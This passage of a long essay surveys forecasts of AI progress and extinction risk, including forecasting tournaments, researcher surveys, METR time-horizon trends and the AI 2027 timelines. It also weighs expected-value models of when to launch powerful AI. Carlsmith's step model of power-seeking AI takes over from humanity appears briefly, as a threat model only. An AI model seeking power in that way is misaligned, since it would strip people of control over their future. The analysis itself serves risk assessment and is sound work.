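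When a developer holds back a new AI model, most users can carry on with the previous one, so a short delay is more like the ban on CFC sprays. If users switch to a more dangerous model from a careless rival, the delay is more like replacing nuclear reactors with coal plants. A ban lasting decades would be closer to the delay of Golden Rice, because patients would go without any treatment that only a more capable model could have found.

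## How well AI progress and risk have been forecast

A developer who delays a release for a year relies on at least two forecasts, one of how capable rival systems will be by then and one of how dangerous the delayed model is. Detailed forecasting models are weakest when past cases are few, conditions keep changing and forecasters seldom find out whether they were right. Conditions change quickly for both forecasts, but new test scores for AI models come out every few weeks, so researchers can check a forecast of progress. Forecasters of catastrophe have no past cases to work from, and nobody would be left to check a forecast of extinction that came true.

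### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* presents the results of its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters, who had predicted accurately in earlier contests, and 80 experts, many of whom studied AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. They forecast alone, then argued about their forecasts in teams, and could win prizes for accuracy and persuasive explanations. The organisers couldn't reward anyone for being right about 2100, so on long-range questions they also asked people to predict the other participants' answers.

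| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. The institute tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed, and reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other. The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might bring the groups closer together. The answer to one of the best questions they found would narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point, on average.

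Humanity's survival to 2100 would provide very little evidence about which forecast was better. The 3% forecast implies a 97% chance of survival and the superforecasters' 0.38% forecast implies a 99.62% chance, so survival would favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.03 to 1.

### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, and that the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what happened on three AI benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

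| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts' better forecasts of AI progress don't show that they are the better guide to extinction risk. They were too optimistic about green technology, and by more than the superforecasters. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, against the superforecasters' $4.50, and the real cost was $7.50. Someone who expects every technology to advance quickly will forecast AI more accurately than hydrogen. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

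The institute also checked whether participants with more accurate short-term forecasts held different views on long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so short-term accuracy didn't help identify whose extinction estimates to trust.

Two very simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend, matched or beat the individual participants. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to slightly beat the no-change rule but not trend extrapolation. These results are limited evidence for simple rules because, as the institute points out, many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Someone who predicts that no unlikely disaster will ever happen will usually score well on such questions. If 50 independent disasters each have a 2% chance of happening, that person has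 a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of a perfect record.

### Panels and surveys

The institute now runs a Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which it regularly asks AI experts and superforecasters new questions. Frequent questions give quicker feedback, though some of the broader ones have no objective answer. Early on, the panel members read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid one had been closest to the truth. The average prediction was 23%, which is not quite the same as a 23% probability of rapid progress because it forecasts the panel's future vote.

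In the wave published in February 2026, respondents predicted when AI would beat superforecasters on a forecasting benchmark. Good Judgment complains in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the institute's summary made the answers sound more bullish than they were. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer.

Surveys of AI researchers cover far more people, but the results depend heavily on wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some were asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others were asked the same question about every occupation, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation is roughly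 a bundle of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain except by the wording. The answers are also unstable over time, since a survey one year earlier had put the date for tasks at 2060.

The answers about extinction are also inconsistent. Researchers gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that future AI causes human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. A separate group gave a median of 10% for the chance that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Mentioning a mechanism probably made the danger easier to imagine.

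A government looking for an expert estimate of the risk of extinction from AI could find 0.38%, 3%, 5% or 10%, depending on whom the researchers asked, how they phrased the question and what time limit they set, if any.

### Extending the time-horizon trend

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known trend in AI progress. It first measures how long skilled people take to complete each of a set of tasks, mostly in software. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it then fits a logistic curve to each model's results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

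P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here h is the time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is 50%, and k controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If k were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed at least 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about 7 hours.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour, and METR's headline estimate was that horizons doubled every seven months. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR also noted, based on only six data points, that horizons might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024. A forecaster could have extended any of these trends by 20 months, to November 2026.

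| Doubling time | Predicted horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 7 hours |
| 5 months | 16 hours |
| 3 months | 102 hours |

METR's update that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the longest public horizon at up to 27 hours and the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The headline trend was therefore too low by a factor of about four. The recent pace was a better guide, but it rested on six data points and gave a range of 16 to 102 hours. The choice of window matters, as it did for investors estimating returns. The comparison is also slightly inexact because METR added harder tasks. Measurements above 16 hours had been unreliable on the old ones.

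In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 3.6 months per doubling, an error that large would move the date of any milestone by only about four months.

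A larger gap separates METR's tasks from ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% reliability with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their own use of AI. The benchmark-based horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If both kinds of horizon grew at the same rate, a factor of 33 would mean a delay of about 18 months. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the trend between June and October 2026, so the delay could be far longer. The comparison has two weaknesses. It infers some METR horizons from a general capability index, and some of the tasks staff give an AI may be impossible for anyone.

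Results from METR's newer tasks support the same conclusion. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A trend measured on tasks with checkable answers can therefore be accurate and still mislead someone who wants to know when AI will take over research.

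### The AI 2027 model

To use METR's trend to predict when AI will reach a milestone, forecasters need a model linking the two. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a path to superhuman AI by the end of 2027. They called that year the most likely one, though their median dates were somewhat later. A supporting timelines model extended METR's trend to the point where AI could replace human programmers.

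In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One target was an assumption, used in part of the model, that each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

4 + 4 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.9² + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

The horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, wherever it starts. Suppose the milestone is a task of about 2,000 hours, or one working year.

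| Horizon today | Time to milestone, steady doubling | Time to milestone, each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 44 months | 27 months |
| 1 minute | 68 months | 33 months |

A starting point 60 times lower delays the milestone by two years if doubling is steady, but by only six months if doubling accelerates. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the assumption of acceleration and hardly at all on the measurements. titotal argued that neither theory nor past data gave that assumption much support.

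The AI 2027 team assumed that growth in AI time horizons would speed up because going from one-year tasks to two-year tasks may take fewer new skills than going from one hour to two. The data so far neither confirm nor rule this out, and none cover tasks that take years. METR found that steady exponential growth fitted the results up to March 2025 much better than a curve that shoots up to infinity. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimates that moving from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so progress hasn't always become easier as tasks get longer.

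Eli Lifland, one of the model's creators, accepted some of the criticisms, and the team replaced the model at the end of 2025. Its forecasts have since changed a lot. The dates below come from Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would choose to keep over its human software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher would replace the company's human researchers too.

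| Forecast made | Milestone | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains the first change. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, largely because of new data, which brings a milestone ten doublings away forward by 15 months. He also lowered the horizon an automated coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. That revision was largely a judgement, made because a new model had impressed him, and at four months per doubling it brings the milestone forward by another six months.

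Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that tying the model to time horizons had "huge weaknesses" because it was unclear what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up those companies' engineers.

The November change followed a single report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from that estimate that AI itself was speeding up progress 1.7 times, which put reality five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario on this measure. METR had said it would not be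 surprised by any overall speedup from 1.3 to 3 times, which the same calculation converts to 1.2 to 2.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check METR's estimate.

On other measures, progress was slower than the scenario predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised this estimate to about 75%. That is a respectable result for such a detailed scenario, which many readers had dismissed as far too fast.

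It is too early to say whether the structured models forecast better than a simple trend, because the milestones they predict haven't arrived. The models do let people see which assumptions most affect the predicted date, as titotal's critique shows. But each extra assumption is another guess, and simpler models can give quite different dates. Thomas Kwa's February 2026 model, listed in METR's *Notes*, has only eight parameters and predicted that AI would do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032.

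### A trend that broke

Forecasts that extend a simple trend can also fail badly. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026, gives OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training. From these figures, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. A forecast based on the earlier rate would have been far off within months.

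How surprising the break is depends on its cause. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong post, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the fast rate partly reflects catching up, and the average over the whole period, about 0.05 a year, might be a better forecast than either the slow or the fast rate. The fast rate is seven times the slow one, and the data don't show which of the three to use.

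The measurements are also in doubt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the test set is small and that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into pieces. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR now puts the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear.

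Two general indices of AI capability show no break in early 2026, when pretraining loss began to improve faster, but they may measure something different from loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. An earlier break showed the opposite pattern. Epoch AI, a research group, found that three of four capability measures sped up around the time that developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, yet OpenAI's loss barely improved in that period. Either kind of measure alone would have missed one of the two accelerations.

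This weakens the case for any single trend line more than the case for simple rules. A forecaster who follows several measures and reacts when one jumps is still using a simple method. Like the one-data-point rule for flu, this method adapts quickly but gives no advance warning, and developers need that warning if they have to secure a model before training it.

### When AI forecasters drew level

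Forecasting has become a test of AI progress. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best AI forecasting systems. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports a statistical tie between teams of ten on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 points a year before. AFP reported that in September AI systems also took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines.

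These results are impressive, and they give governments a cheap source of decent forecasts on many practical questions, such as whether a bill will pass by August. But the results don't show that either team can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. Hundreds of questions resolve within months, so a forecaster who says 10% too often finds out and adjusts. These short-term questions also tend to have useful precedents. For a bill, a forecaster can start from how often similar bills passed.

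A catastrophe forecaster has neither advantage. Suppose the true chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year and one forecaster says 0.1%. There is about a 90% chance that ten years will pass without a catastrophe, and that forecaster's record will then look slightly better than that of someone who said 1%. More training on short-term questions won't correct the error and might reinforce it, because on most such questions the dramatic outcome doesn't happen. When the professionals and the AI systems agree on an extinction probability, they may share a mistake, since they draw on much the same arguments.

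### Are extinction probabilities too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) argues that no set of past cases resembles such an event, and that no well-tested theory would yield a probability. That leaves subjective judgement, and they regard the resulting figures as feelings presented as numbers.

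They accept that some people forecast well on ordinary questions, but argue that nobody can measure that skill for unique or very rare events. They also suspect that the published estimates are too high, partly because people tend to overestimate very small probabilities. A forecaster who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million loses almost nothing on a standard accuracy score, but a policymaker who multiplies that 1% by eight billion lives gets an answer 10,000 times too large.

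One reply is that a policymaker can't avoid probabilities by refusing to state them. In the example of a release that gains 1 or loses 99, anyone who allows the release on expected-value grounds treats the chance of catastrophe as below 1%, even if they never write that down. Writing it down at least lets others object to it. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) that people can use a probability to say how likely they think an event is, and needn't also convey how much evidence they have. For example, they can give a 50% chance of heads both for a fair coin and for a coin they know is biased in an unknown direction.

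This defends the use of probabilities in general, but it doesn't make a particular estimate good enough for a particular decision. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest when an answer depends on the exact figure. If the threshold is 1%, the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% lead to opposite decisions, and nothing in their track records shows which to prefer. (Both figures cover all AI up to 2100 rather than one release, so a real comparison would need yet another guess.)

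The suspicion that the estimates are too high is less convincing. Estimates of tiny probabilities may be too high in general, but in the one large test available, forecasters underestimated AI progress, and the group with the lower extinction estimates underestimated it more. This is weak evidence about risk, because faster progress need not mean more danger and forecasters' accuracy did not correlate with their views on risk. Still, it gives no reason to lower the estimates. If the estimates are unreliable, a confident claim that the risk is negligible is unreliable too.

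Narayanan and Kapoor still favour government action on the risk, but through policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of estimates, even if the risk turned out to be negligible. Requiring developers to protect a model's weights from thieves is plausibly such a policy, since it also protects against ordinary crime. A long halt to AI development does not qualify, because its value depends heavily on the size of the risk.

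Better evidence may arrive, but the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving warned in an October 2026 essay in TIME that the answers may come too late. The tournament's first results took three years, and the next large set of its questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If METR's time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would be more than 1,000 times as long by the start of 2030 as they are now. The trend may well speed up or slow down before then, but a regulator who waits for the 2030 results before deciding how to treat frontier models will have let developers release several generations of them.

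## Expected-value models of AI risk

Philosophers and economists have built models that turn unreliable probabilities into advice about whether to build powerful AI and when to launch it. The advice varies enormously. If the chance that superintelligence kills everyone starts at 50% and falls slowly, the best delay is zero under one model and more than a century under another. Most of that gap arises because the modellers chose to maximise different things.

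### Years of life for people alive today

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, looks for the date to launch superintelligence that gives people now alive the most years of life, leaving out everyone not yet born. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a fatal disease rather than to Russian roulette, because without superintelligence, people will die anyway.

His simplest version needs three inputs. Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left. If the launch goes well, new medicine holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. With probability x, the launch kills everyone immediately. Launching now rather than never then raises life expectancy if

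(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97%.

The threshold is high mainly because of the assumed 1,400 years of life. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Discounting matters nearly as much. At a discount rate of 3%, each year of life counts for about 3% less than the year before. By Bostrom's formulas, the ordinary life is then worth about 18 years and the long one about 33, so the threshold falls from 97% to 44%.

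The model also treats death as the worst outcome. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter objects that a near miss could leave most people in permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. If there is a 10% chance of a fate as bad as the 1,400 years would be good, the tolerable chance of extinction falls from 97% to 77%. The drop is twice the added risk because a good outcome is replaced by an equally bad one.

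### How long to wait

Bostrom then lets the risk fall over time as safety research advances. If the risk starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r, it is p₀e^(−rt) after t years. Let m₀ be the annual death rate today (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The expected years of life from launching at time t are

(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first part is the life people get before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see it, times the chance that it goes well, times 1,400 years. This total is highest if the launch comes when the risk has fallen to

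(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

About 2.5% of people die for each year that launch is delayed, so waiting stops being worthwhile once safety research lowers the risk too slowly to make up for those deaths. If the risk falls by 10% a year (from 50% to 45%, then to 40.5%, and so on), it is best to launch when the risk reaches about 19%.

Someone who cares only about humanity's survival would weigh the risk from AI against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits, as Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) does. If those dangers add up to h a year and the AI risk falls by a fraction r a year, the AI risk at which it is best to launch becomes h/(h + r). With h at 0.1% and r at 10%, that is just under 1%.

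The table applies these formulas to a risk that starts at 50%. The three middle columns count only people now alive.

| Yearly fall in risk | Wait with no discounting | Wait with 3% discounting | Wait with 3% discounting, if life becomes twice as good | Wait if only humanity's survival counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 22 years | 0 | 117 years |
| 10% | 9 years | 11 years | 7 years | 38 years |
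| 50% | 4 years | 4 years | 3 years | 8 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 3.1 years |

Without discounting, the best delay for people now alive is longest when safety progresses at a moderate rate, because waiting achieves too little when progress is very slow and the work is soon done when it is very fast. Discounting lengthens the delay because it reduces the value of distant centuries of life more than that of the next few decades. At 2% progress, the best delay is zero without discounting, 22 years with it, and zero again if life after the launch is also twice as good. Nobody knows which of these three sets of assumptions is right, so the model gives little guidance at that rate of progress.

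The value given to future people affects the model's result most, though much less when safety improves quickly. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to take a risk of a few percent, and he warns that people who care mostly about their own survival should accept more risk.

People alive today would also disagree about when to launch. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. Someone with eight years left to live does best with an immediate launch, while someone with 60 years left does best with a launch in about 13 years. Bostrom adds that giving priority to the worst off would usually favour an earlier date, because the old and the sick can't wait.

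In a more detailed version, safety research advances moderately until a system is ready to launch, speeds up sharply once researchers can study that system, and then slows down. The best plan is often to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the sharp speed-up doesn't come, developers who hurried will have a dangerous system and less time to make it safe. Bostrom also lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as driving the research into secret military projects, and he doesn't endorse any particular policy.

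Bostrom's critics mostly attack the objective. In the LessWrong discussion, they argue that the choice of moral framework settles the answer before any calculation, and that real people care about their children and the future of humanity. Bostrom replies that he would not defend the framework as correct, but that it may be part of a sensible view and is worth working out. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for speeding up AI, a position he calls "abhorrent". The critics are right that the framework determines the result, and with so many tables in the paper, readers can easily overlook the title's restriction to "existing people".

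### Economic growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones puts money on the other side of the scale. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), society can use an AI technology that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years, T, to use it before giving it up for good. If g is the growth rate, δ the annual risk and c today's consumption, the aim is to maximise

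e^(−δT) × u(c × e^(gT))

which is the chance of surviving T years times the utility, u, of the consumption people enjoy afterwards. The best time to stop is when a year of life has become worth g/δ times a year's consumption. With these numbers that is 10 times, and Jones puts today's value at about 6.

As people get richer, they value staying alive more relative to extra consumption. How fast this happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption adds less utility as consumption rises. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same utility, and if γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

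| Annual risk | Best period of use and total risk if γ = 1 | Best period of use and total risk if γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 140 years, 50% | 11 years, 5% |
| 1% | 40 years, 33% | 4.5 years, 4% |
| 2% | Never use it | Never use it |

The total risk that society should accept depends heavily on γ, and economists have no agreed value for it. When the annual risk is 1%, the acceptable total is about eight times as high in one column as in the other. A lower annual risk leads to a higher total risk because society uses the technology for longer.

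Bostrom notes that Jones's planner tolerates much more risk if AI also prevents deaths. This is because the value of extra years of life diminishes more slowly than the value of extra consumption. Bostrom's γ for years of life, taken from health economics, is only 0.26. The two models therefore reach different conclusions partly because Jones's model treats the benefit of AI as greater wealth, while Bostrom's treats it as longer life.

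### Multiplying the steps to catastrophe

Both models take the risk as an input. Carlsmith tried to estimate it in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he first circulated in 2021. He split the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier steps had happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People become able to build AI systems that plan and act strategically with advanced skills | 65% |
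| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that seek power but still look worth deploying | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. The two steps at 40% could raise the result most, since doubling either one would double it. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

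Long chains like this one tend to produce low numbers, because cautious people hesitate to put any step close to 100%. If each of the six steps were given 80%, the product would be 26%, and at 90% it would be 53%. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. A chain also covers only one route to disaster and omits others, such as a terrorist using AI to make a weapon.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the question round and list the ways humanity could survive the next few thousand years. AI might never become powerful enough to destroy us because the science is too hard. Governments might ban the research. Powerful AI systems might have goals that leave us alone. Or people might manage to detect and disable every system that doesn't. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the probability of doom is

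f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × f₄

where each f is the chance that one of these safeguards fails if the earlier ones already have.

If each safeguard has a 50% chance of working, the probability of doom is 6.25%. That probability rises to about 66% if each has a 10% chance of working, and falls to one in 10,000 if each has a 90% chance. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that ruling out a serious risk would require unreasonable confidence in the survival stories.

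It is easy to multiply the wrong numbers when estimating the chance that every safeguard fails. Suppose there are four safeguards, and AI safety is equally likely to be a hard problem, in which case each safeguard has a 90% chance of failing, or an easy one, in which case each has a 10% chance. Each safeguard then has a 50% chance of failing overall, and multiplying those figures gives a 6.25% chance that all four fail. The correct answer is (0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴)/2, or about 33%, because if one safeguard has failed, the problem is probably hard and the next is likely to fail too.

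Strengthening one safeguard can weaken another. Cappelen and colleagues point out that an accident might persuade governments to ban dangerous research, so preventing accidents could make a ban less likely. Suppose doom happens only if four safeguards all fail, and each has a 50% chance of failing. The probability of doom is then 6.25%. If better monitoring cuts the chance that oversight fails to 40% but raises the chance that no ban happens to 70%, the probability of doom rises to 7%.

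This method tends to overestimate the risk, unlike Carlsmith's, because it leaves out any survival story that nobody thought of. The philosopher Leonard Dung suggests treating its result as an upper bound and using models of the routes to disaster for a lower bound. Cappelen and colleagues, replying to critics, accept this in principle but doubt that they have missed much. They compare making their estimate to guessing whether a friend will skip a party when you know the usual reasons people stay home. That comparison seems too generous, since we learned those reasons by seeing friends skip parties and have no similar experience with AI catastrophes.

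### When a rival will launch anyway

These models all have either a single decision-maker or none. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) instead models two rivals racing to deploy an AI system that gives the winner nearly everything. Suppose a safe launch is worth 10 to whoever goes first, and each launch has a 10% chance of a catastrophe that costs both sides 1,000.

launch first: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −91

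wait while the rival launches: −0.1 × 1,000 = −100

Launching first is better by 9, and would be even if the loss from the catastrophe were a million, because the shared loss appears on both lines and cancels out. Both sides would much prefer that nobody launched, but a bigger catastrophe doesn't give either one a reason to stop. Tan calls this range of cases the "suicide region" and suggests shrinking it by making developers pay for unsafe launches or share the prize.

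The cancellation depends on the risk being the same whoever launches. In this example, waiting is better if it lowers the risk by more than 0.9 percentage points, perhaps because the rival then has time for more tests. Tan also cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which both sides can hold back if the danger is larger than the advantage of going first and they reach an understanding before the race begins.

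### The best-looking option is usually overrated

Any method that picks the option with the highest estimate will tend to pick an overestimated one. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. Suppose five options are equally good, and an analyst estimates each one with an error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 10. The largest of five such errors averages 11.6, so the option with the highest estimate will on average look 11.6 better than it is. With ten options, the average overestimate is 15.4.

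The curse can make releasing a model look better than holding it back. Suppose holding it back is worth 0, and a developer considers five release plans that are each really worth −5. With the same errors, each plan has a 31% chance of looking better than holding. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%. Something similar happens when five developers separately judge the same dangerous technology, because one overoptimistic developer is enough to release it.

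Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each estimate towards a prior, and to shrink the less reliable ones more. Suppose the true values of release plans vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 5. The share of an estimate to keep is

5²/(5² + error²)

If one plan has an estimated value of 20 with an error of 10, the correction keeps 20% of the estimate and reduces it to 4. If another has an estimated value of 12 with an error of 3, the correction keeps about 74% and reduces it to 8.8, so the plan that looked worse is the better choice. A developer with few past cases has to guess how strong to make the correction, as with any prior, but even a rough correction is probably better than none.

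### When the analysis itself is wrong

The whole argument behind an expected-value model can be wrong, not only its numbers. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one of the fuel's ingredients.

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg considered this problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), partly in response to fears that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. Their correction is the one in the first release example, where a 5% chance of a mistaken analysis raised a 0.1% risk to about 1.1%. The smaller the original estimate, the more the correction matters. Take the most optimistic survival-stories estimate, a one-in-10,000 chance of doom. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the analysis is badly wrong, and that the risk is 20% if so:

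0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.0%

This is about 200 times the original estimate.

The same allowance for error lowers very high estimates, so someone who puts the chance of doom at 99% should say about 91%. Model error is therefore a reason to distrust extreme confidence in either direction, and it favours caution mainly when someone claims that a risk is negligible.

A second argument of a different kind is often more useful than more work on the original one. If two independent analyses both gave one in 10,000 and each had a 10% chance of being flawed, there would be only a 1% chance that both were flawed, and the overall estimate would fall to 0.2%. But independent analyses of AI risk are hard to find. Two teams can make the same mistake if both assume that an AI system will behave in use as it did in testing.

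### When the worst case outweighs everything else

Extreme outcomes can also dominate the expected loss. Suppose each tenfold increase in the size of a disaster makes it five times less likely. A loss of 10 has a probability of 1/5 and adds 2 to the expected loss. A loss of 100 has a probability of 1/25 and adds 4, a loss of 1,000 adds 8, and the total grows without limit. If each tenfold increase made a disaster 20 times less likely, each addition would be half the previous one and the total would be modest. Researchers would need data on extreme disasters to tell which case applies, but no such disasters have happened.

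The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 2009 how this could happen with climate change, in a result called the dismal theorem. Because data are limited, people don't know how variable the climate's response to greenhouse gases is. Allowing for that ignorance gives extreme warming a much higher probability than a bell curve would, and the probability falls slowly as the warming gets worse. In his model, the harm from losing consumption also rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Together, these make the expected harm infinite, so society should spend almost any amount to reduce the danger.

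William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions, where probabilities fall slowly enough as the harm grows and the harm has no upper limit. If harm were unlimited, society should also spend nearly everything it has to remove a tiny chance of an asteroid strike, which nobody does or thinks we should do. He also argued that people can change course as they learn more about the climate.

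After Nordhaus's reply, Weitzman's theorem is better read as a warning about models than as support for aggressive precaution, which is how Tan uses it. One remedy is to cap the largest loss and show how the answer changes with the cap. The cap for extinction is about 8 billion deaths if only people alive today count, and much higher if future people count too. If the future could hold 10¹⁶ lives, a one-in-a-million change in the chance of extinction changes the expected number of lives by 10 billion, more than everyone alive today. The answer then depends on distinguishing a probability of one in a million from one in a billion, which nobody can do.

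Very large benefits cause the same problem. A modeller who imagines that a successful launch would lead to trillions of happy lives, and who thinks delay might lose that chance forever, can justify almost any present danger.

### One long argument or several short ones

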